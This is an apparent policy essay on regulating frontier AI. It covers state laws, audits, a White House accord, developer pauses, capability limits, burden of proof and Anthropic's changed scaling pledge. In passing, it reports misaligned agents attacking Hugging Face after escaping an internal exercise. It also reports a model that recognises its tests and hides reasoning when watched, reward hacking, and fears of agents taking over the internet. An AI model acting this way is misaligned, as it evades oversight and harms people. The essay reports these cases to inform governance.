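California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists a 72-hour deadline for these reports and a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation.

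The difference in deadlines could affect whether officials can help stop an attack. Suppose a company's own agents carry out a five-day attack, like the one on Hugging Face, and the company notices on the first day. A report within 72 hours would reach officials while the attack was still under way, whereas a report after 15 days would reach them ten days after it ended, though it could still help other developers fix the same flaw.

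These laws cost companies little, but a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so it is a weak deterrent. They also let each company decide what its framework contains. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that, since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A company could therefore comply with the law while following a weak policy.

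The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy, which TheZvi takes as a sign that companies will prepare one document for the law and another for real use. Incident reports are harder to reduce to a formality, because hiding a specific event is riskier than writing a vague policy.

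### Audits

Illinois adopted a stronger requirement in July 2026. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find out whether a company does what it promised in its framework, which readers of the framework can't. Audits require companies to pay fees, commit staff time and expose trade secrets.

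The audits don't begin until 2028, and they happen only once a year. At the pace METR measured in 2025, the length of the tasks that AI can complete would more than triple between audits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests placing outside evaluators permanently inside each developer, with access like an employee's. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to admit such evaluators, but TheZvi reports that neither has given them the full access it promised, partly to keep intellectual property secret.

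Access also achieves little if nobody has to act on the results. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could recognise about half of its tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers including loss of control. Regulators could then block the release, training or even internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

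Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that approving models one at a time is bound to fail, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes their fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to any system that approves a model whenever auditors find nothing wrong. It is weaker if a model that auditors can't assess stays blocked, as Astra would have.

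### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment.
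- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord applied immediately and nationwide, whereas the first audits in Illinois will not take place until 2028. But the accord is voluntary. According to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor whose methods suit it.

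AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the signatories gave up nothing, because they already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. The 308-word text they signed has no deadlines or penalties. It does mention that the measures may later become law, which AI Central sees as the text's real value to the signatories. They would have written rules that fit their own organisations, while smaller competitors would have to build the same structure from nothing. A legislature could avoid this by covering only frontier companies, as Amodei proposes, but it would have to define the frontier by model capabilities as well as revenue.

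The accord would not slow AI development even if every company followed it perfectly. Its auditors check whether controls work but have no authority over how fast capabilities advance. In Gan's race model, most of the risk remained even after a large increase in safety research, unless there was also a common limit on speed.

### Developers that slow themselves down

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). 80,000 Hours reports that the pause on the company's biggest training run lasted a few weeks and followed the discovery that Astra was extremely good at hacking. The pause gave staff time to tighten security and run more tests. OpenAI has since cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

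That month Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study the faults in models that act as agents. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these faults.

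Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training its next model, known as pretraining, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Outsiders can't easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when it is ready to resume. The delay is probably real, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. However, UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued and will recover some of the lost time.

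Amodei wants a law to replace Anthropic's 14-day wait with one of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, but safety research would be exempt. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four such steps a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however quickly AI could build its successor. Anthropic's rule would allow 26. The law would not limit how large each step could be.

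Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI thinks these waiting periods are too short and would let companies get dangerously close to AI that improves itself without human involvement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them. According to Common Dreams, he complained that the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

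Other critics find the same plan excessive. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that Amodei worries about aligning AI but neglects the officials who could switch it off. Officials could abuse such a power, but a 90-day wait gives them much less of it than requiring a licence to develop AI at all, especially if they must publish their reasons for every extension.

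### A limit on pretraining loss

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman acknowledges that this is a "high-level idea" and that the details will matter a lot.

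OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position *i* in a text of *N* words, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that predicts better has lower loss and perplexity, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. Companies calculate these figures after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text (in practice, word fragments) but hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning.

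Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that the figure leaves out everything a model learns in that second stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
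|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on how low a model's loss can go could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. An agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. It would also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that faulty grading in that stage can teach models to chase high scores, and the experiments on o3 by Højmark and colleagues support this concern.

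Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model internally. But he accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI wants its first limit to address this problem, and it also intends to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity could therefore serve as one warning sign, though not as the limit itself.

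The larger gap in OpenAI's proposal is enforcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should lie, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal also gives governments no particular role. A company that kept to the limit would have to trust that its rivals were doing the same.

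### A slowdown between the United States and China

Governments could enforce limits that companies can't enforce on one another. For example, the AI Futures Project suggested capping the existential risk from each company at about 1% a month. This would limit that risk directly, but regulators would have to rely on estimates that can differ by a factor of ten or more.

AI Futures Project also makes a more ambitious proposal, "Plan A", in *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but believes they can slow it down enough for the world to prepare. If both countries keep to the agreement, neither has to fear falling behind by being careful, and researchers gain ten years.

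Under the earlier test, each year of delay must cut the probability of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to justify postponing the benefits, so a ten-year delay must cut it by about 8 points. That is impossible if the risk is only 4%. But if weaker AI delivered three quarters of the medical benefits during the delay, a cut of 2 points would be enough. The AI Futures Project also starts from much higher estimates of the risk than the regulator's, and its proposal is more reasonable given those estimates.

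The United States might be able to slow down somewhat without waiting for China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They learn from the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change.

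Restricting computing power or the use of AI in research would use up more of the American lead over China, though ChinaTalk doubts that the United States would lose it entirely. This weakens the claim that any American restraint would let China win, but only for short delays, because a lead of about a year wouldn't last through a ten-year delay.

Neither government has welcomed a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's first proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei mentions one small step since then, an incident hotline between the two countries. It costs very little and would be useful in a crisis even if they never agreed on anything else.

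### An international halt

The most drastic measure is a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for closer regulation. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI applications.

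Scher and colleagues think their agreement would have been technically sufficient if countries had adopted it at the time, but they warn that new methods of developing AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist. The ban on research partly addresses the risk from new methods, but it also makes the treaty intrusive, since inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as data centres. A halt also raises the reward for cheating, because a small hidden project may be enough to take the lead if everyone else has stopped. Under a managed slowdown, it would have to compete with large legal projects.

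In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a national version in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that their bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The pause fits the Commission's review test because it has an end condition, but the permanent ban fails it because the ban would remain even if researchers found a reliable way to control such systems.

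In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject all measures of this kind, arguing that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology with ordinary problems such as inequality. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, so that it can absorb whatever harm occurs. Resilience is worth building in any case, but it can't replace preventing extinction or permanent disempowerment, because people can't recover from either.

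### Matching measures to the probability

The table extends the graded triggers to the measures discussed here. Each row adds to the ones above it.

| Ten-year probability of catastrophe | Measures to add | Worth having if the threat proves small? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.01% | Safety research, monitoring, published frameworks and incident reports | Yes |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | Independent audits and outside tests, with a regulator able to block a model | Mostly, because they also expose hacking and misuse |
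| 0.1% to 1% | Waiting periods, and delays of weeks or months | Only if they improve security |
| 1% to 10% | A common slowdown under a government limit, with a review each year | No |
| Above 10% | A delay of many years agreed with China, or an international halt | No |

Above the 0.1% tolerability limit, which row applies depends partly on how many lives would be lost through delay. By the same test of lives lost and saved, a six-week delay has to cut the risk by about 0.09 percentage points and a 90-day delay by 0.2 points. If the risk is 1%, a one-year delay would have to remove four fifths of it, which is too much to expect, but a 90-day delay would have to remove only a fifth. If the risk is 4%, removing a fifth of it is enough to justify a one-year delay. A ten-year delay would have to remove four fifths of a 10% risk, so it belongs in the last row.

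These boundaries are rough and are based only on the interests of people now alive. Anyone who gives weight to future generations would accept the longer delays at lower probabilities. A halt can also be right at probabilities well below 10% if no developer can show that it could regain control of its models.

A regulator with a best estimate of 4% would therefore make the accord's audits compulsory, give someone the power to act on the results, and set a common limit on speed. Existing state laws cover only the first row and part of the second. Companies have tried delays of a few weeks, the mildest measures in the third row, but no law requires them. Le Pogam would find even the 90-day wait excessive, which would be right if the probability were low enough. Sanders would find a slowdown too weak, which would be right at a high enough probability.

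## Assign the burden of proof and set the terms of review

If the law had required OpenAI to show that its Astra model was safe, the outside testers' inconclusive finding would have blocked its release. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and for AI it often is. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

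### How much a developer should have to show

The Wingspread statement puts the burden on whoever proposes an activity, but it doesn't specify how much proof is enough. The weakest standard a regulator could set is that nobody has found evidence of danger. A developer could meet it by not looking very hard, and even thorough testing supports less than people might expect. If a model fails a fraction *p* of the time, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

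*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A run of 3,000 tests without a failure rules out a failure rate above 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take 3 million such tests. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

A safety case is more demanding, because the developer has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft and cars now use them too.

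British safety law also requires operators to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. ONR lets nuclear operators stop reducing risk only when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit. A measure that cut the ten-year probability of extinction by only 0.01 percentage points would save 33,000 of 330 million Americans on average, a benefit of $231 billion at $7 million per life. Under ALARP, a developer could hardly skip such a measure to save a few weeks. But a developer that had already done everything practicable could satisfy ALARP with a 4% risk remaining, so a regulator also needs a tolerability limit. The safety case would then have to show that the risk is below the limit and that no reasonable measure could reduce it further.

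### What safety engineers ask for

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI safety cases with established practice, in which engineers start by describing the system and listing the ways it could cause harm. They remove the hazards they can, make the others less likely or less severe, and record the remaining risk. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it. This work starts before anyone builds the system and continues until the system is retired.

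For example, a model's training data contains information about chemical and biological weapons, and there is too much data for the developer to remove all of that information. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds safeguards for requests that still get through. The developer then records the remaining risk and any new problem the training caused, such as a tendency to flatter users.

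Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases mostly start too late. These cases concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release, and often rely on tests that failed to find a problem. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. The attack on Hugging Face supports this criticism. It began in an internal exercise, so a safety case limited to customer release would not have covered it.

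Some AI safety cases also have gaps in their reasoning. One published template offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Other work implies that a company's organisation and safety culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that they matter more for the most capable systems, because people understand less about how those systems work and so depend more on the company being careful.

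A safety case can also become a formality, which engineers call "paper safety". In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A developer could make the same mistake by treating the absence of incidents with earlier models as evidence that a new one is safe.

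Established methods may not fully solve these problems. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative techniques to struggle with AI, and note that the industry has no agreed standards from which to derive detailed safety requirements. The risk owner's role also differs, because a company that accepts a remaining risk of extinction accepts it for everyone.

### Can anyone prove a negative?

Reversing the burden of proof requires a developer to support positive claims that other people can check, for example that staff can shut down every copy of a model within ten minutes, or that monitors catch a known share of deliberately planted misbehaviour. Critics argue that a duty to show safety amounts to a ban because nobody can prove a negative, but the developer doesn't have to prove that harm is impossible. Unforeseen dangers remain, which is a reason to require a margin of safety and continued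 monitoring.

The objection has more force when no developer can meet the standard. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND for the claim that the highest level of security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, is "currently not possible". A regulator that required this level would impose a halt, and should justify it as one, taking into account what would be lost by waiting.

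The regulator should also have to show that the threat is credible. Once it has, the burden of proof should pass to the developer, because the developer has most of the information. In 1995 Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice made this argument in a dissent on French nuclear tests. A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic applied a similar rule to governments that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea. They had to report scientific studies showing that dumping would not endanger people or marine life.

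### Who should assess the proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Under the company's own, weaker procedure, its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally approve each risk report. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and the report's published version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's trustees, who help oversee the company, can also request a review. Williams and Freund object in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company will mostly be "grading its own homework".

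The policy has good rules for reviewers. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, shouldn't depend on its approval for their income, and publish their findings. A regulator could adopt these rules but appoint the reviewers itself and pay them from a levy on developers. According to AFP's *Doomsday tech*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell would go further and require a licence, as governments do in aviation and medicine.

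Reviewers also need a reason to look for faults. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that writing a safety case distorts a company's judgement, and would rather have companies report evidence about risk. Some researchers propose a second document, a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But when the same company builds a model, tests it and profits from its release, it makes sense to pay someone to argue that the model is dangerous. A regulator could ask one of the appointed reviewers to make that argument without requiring a separate document.

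### Is there a legal duty to act?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's extinction risk. They consider precaution a general principle of international law because it appears in treaties on climate, biodiversity and chemicals, and states have extended it from the environment to public health. They think the principle applies to AI because many experts fear irreversible harm while others doubt the threat exists.

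The rest of the argument is based on the right to life. States must refrain from killing and must also protect people from threats to life, including those created by private companies. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil rights, requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats". In a 2022 decision about Australia, it considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to dangerous activities, such as a waste site near homes, and expects states to regulate how they are licensed, run and supervised. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI too, but leave open what form the rules should take.

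The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change supports part of this reasoning. The Court held that a state fails in its duty of care if it disregards plausible indications of risk. It also told states to assess the cumulative effect of activities that look insignificant on their own, which is how Thoma and Vredenburgh would have governments judge a series of risky acts. But the Court was interpreting a duty to prevent environmental harm, and it described precaution as a guide to how careful states must be. As Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) notes, the opinion isn't binding.

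Other rulings count against the argument. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach to a river treaty did not reverse the burden of proof. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate" risk to life. In 1997 it ruled against people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they hadn't shown that renewing its licence put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues reply that the immediacy requirement comes from cases about protecting particular individuals, and that courts have taken a broader view of dangers to society. They read the later cases fairly, but no court has applied those cases to AI.

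Enforcement is weaker still, because human rights treaties bind states, not companies, and most frontier developers are in the United States or China. The United States hasn't accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China hasn't ratified the treaty that the committee monitors. A case against a European government would be easier to bring but would affect few developers. The law gives a minister a good argument for investigating the threat and supervising developers, but it doesn't establish a duty to halt development.

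### Europe and the United States

The EU treaties name the precautionary principle in their environmental provisions, and EU courts have extended it to health and consumer safety. In *Artegodan*, a case about medicines, the General Court held that protecting public health takes precedence over economic interests. In 2016 the EU's highest court held that legislators had to act on electronic cigarettes once they knew of serious scientific information about possible risks. But precaution can't rest on a purely hypothetical threat, and officials must still apply the Commission's criteria, including proportionality. EU law therefore gives officials a general basis for precaution but doesn't specify how strict an AI rule should be.

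The United States has no equivalent general principle, so the burden depends on the statute. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. In 1980, by contrast, the Supreme Court rejected a stricter workplace limit on benzene because the regulator hadn't first shown a significant risk. The leading opinion didn't require scientific certainty. It suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly be insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. A 1% risk from AI is ten times that, so a legal dispute would probably be about whether the estimate has enough support.

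California tried to put more of the burden on AI developers in 2024. SB 1047 would have required them to build in a shutdown mechanism before training a model and to assess whether the model could cause critical harm before releasing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The state laws now in force mostly require companies to disclose information, so an American regulator who wanted a full safety case would first need new legislation.

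### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once halted some of their own research, then resumed it under rules that they later relaxed. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The first kind could give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so the moratorium had a review point from the start.

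In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria weakened so that they could not easily survive outside the lab. Scientists agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

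Researchers then tested these fears. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe inserted DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other studies found that the weakened laboratory strain survived poorly in the human gut. NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed little or no special approval.

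The moratorium was reasonable even though the danger turned out to be small, because in 1974 nobody had done the experiments that showed this, and waiting about seven months for the conference did little harm. Asilomar supports a temporary pause better than it supports letting scientists regulate themselves. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at local universities while a panel of residents examined them. The panel recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, which suggests that people outside a field can judge its safety if they have time and access to experts.

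AI differs from recombinant DNA research in ways that make it harder both to stop the work and to relax the rules later. NIH could withhold grants from laboratories that broke its rules, but frontier developers rely on private investors and compete for large profits. An AI model might also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which bacteria can't do. A clean record for one model provides limited evidence about a more capable successor, whereas results about a bacterial strain stayed valid for years. A regulator can copy Asilomar's narrow scope, early review and graded rules, but should expect to need new evidence for each generation of models.

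### Conditions for tightening, relaxing and ending a precaution

Regulators should decide what evidence would change a precaution before they know which side the evidence will support. These conditions are illustrative and use the thresholds set earlier.

| Precaution | Tighten it if | Relax or end it if |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case and outside tests for each more capable model | Agents escape containment again, or models recognise most of the tests | The estimated risk stays below 0.01% for two annual reviews in a row |
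| 90-day wait before a new model does AI research | Researchers find a serious fault late in the wait | Several generations pass without the wait revealing any fault that earlier tests missed |
| Common slowdown | The estimated risk rises, or a developer fails to contain its models | The best estimate falls below 0.1%, or delay stops reducing the risk and nobody can make it useful |
| Halt for one developer | The developer resumes training in secret | Outside assessors see it regain control in repeated unannounced drills |

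A regulator also has to decide what happens if the evidence is still inconclusive at the review. This determines who bears the burden of proof, since supporters have to make the case for renewing a restriction that expires automatically, and opponents have to make the case for ending one that continues. A duty to produce a safety case should continue by default, since it costs relatively little. A general halt should expire unless the legislature renews it, because it postpones medical benefits and could become permanent through neglect. Individual developers would still have to meet the safety standard after the halt expired.

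### Restrictions that nobody revisits

The Delaney Clause, an American law from 1958, forbids food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Congress exempted pesticide residues in 1996 but kept the rule for additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew approval for the dye Red No. 3 because it causes cancer in male rats. The agency said the mechanism doesn't occur in humans, but the law didn't allow it to act on that knowledge.

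An AI restriction could go the same way if it has no review date or if nobody is responsible for proposing its repeal. Another warning sign is officials repeatedly renewing a rule without funding research that could show it is unnecessary. A limit based on computing power is especially likely to become outdated as algorithms improve.

### Anthropic's removed pledge

A precaution can also fail if someone changes its trigger just before it takes effect. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed that commitment.

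The company argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. It also said that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments were slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, the company also reasoned that a trigger with burdensome consequences gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached it.

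Critics regard the change as a broken promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. However, the original text had an exception for extreme emergencies, and the second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still think removing the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

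The timing supports the critics. Anthropic acknowledged that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, and said it was changing the policy before they reached the higher levels. Under the old policy, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the company had to argue that it had reduced risks to acceptable levels. The new policy dropped this requirement and kept only a later threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. But Anthropic explained the change publicly and kept the safeguards it already had. Even if its reasons were sincere, the pledge no longer restrained the company when compliance was about to become burdensome.

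Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument for safety, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. In November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model, although no pledge required it to. Amodei may extend the delay if the company is "not satisfied" with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company has set a review date, but it will decide for itself what counts as satisfactory progress.

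Some of Anthropic's newer goals are easier to check. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug-bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and the deadline of January 1, 2027, and records that the company met the goal in October. Outsiders can therefore see whether Anthropic changed the goal, although the company still judged its own success.

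A board that wants its triggers to last should publish them and have outsiders decide when a model has reached one. Anthropic's policy lets the company put a revised version into effect the day it publishes it, and the company issued four further versions between February and July 2026. A regulator could instead require several months' notice and outside approval for any change that weakens a trigger, and apply the change only to models whose training starts afterwards. A developer could then correct a bad trigger but couldn't exempt a model that was about to reach it.
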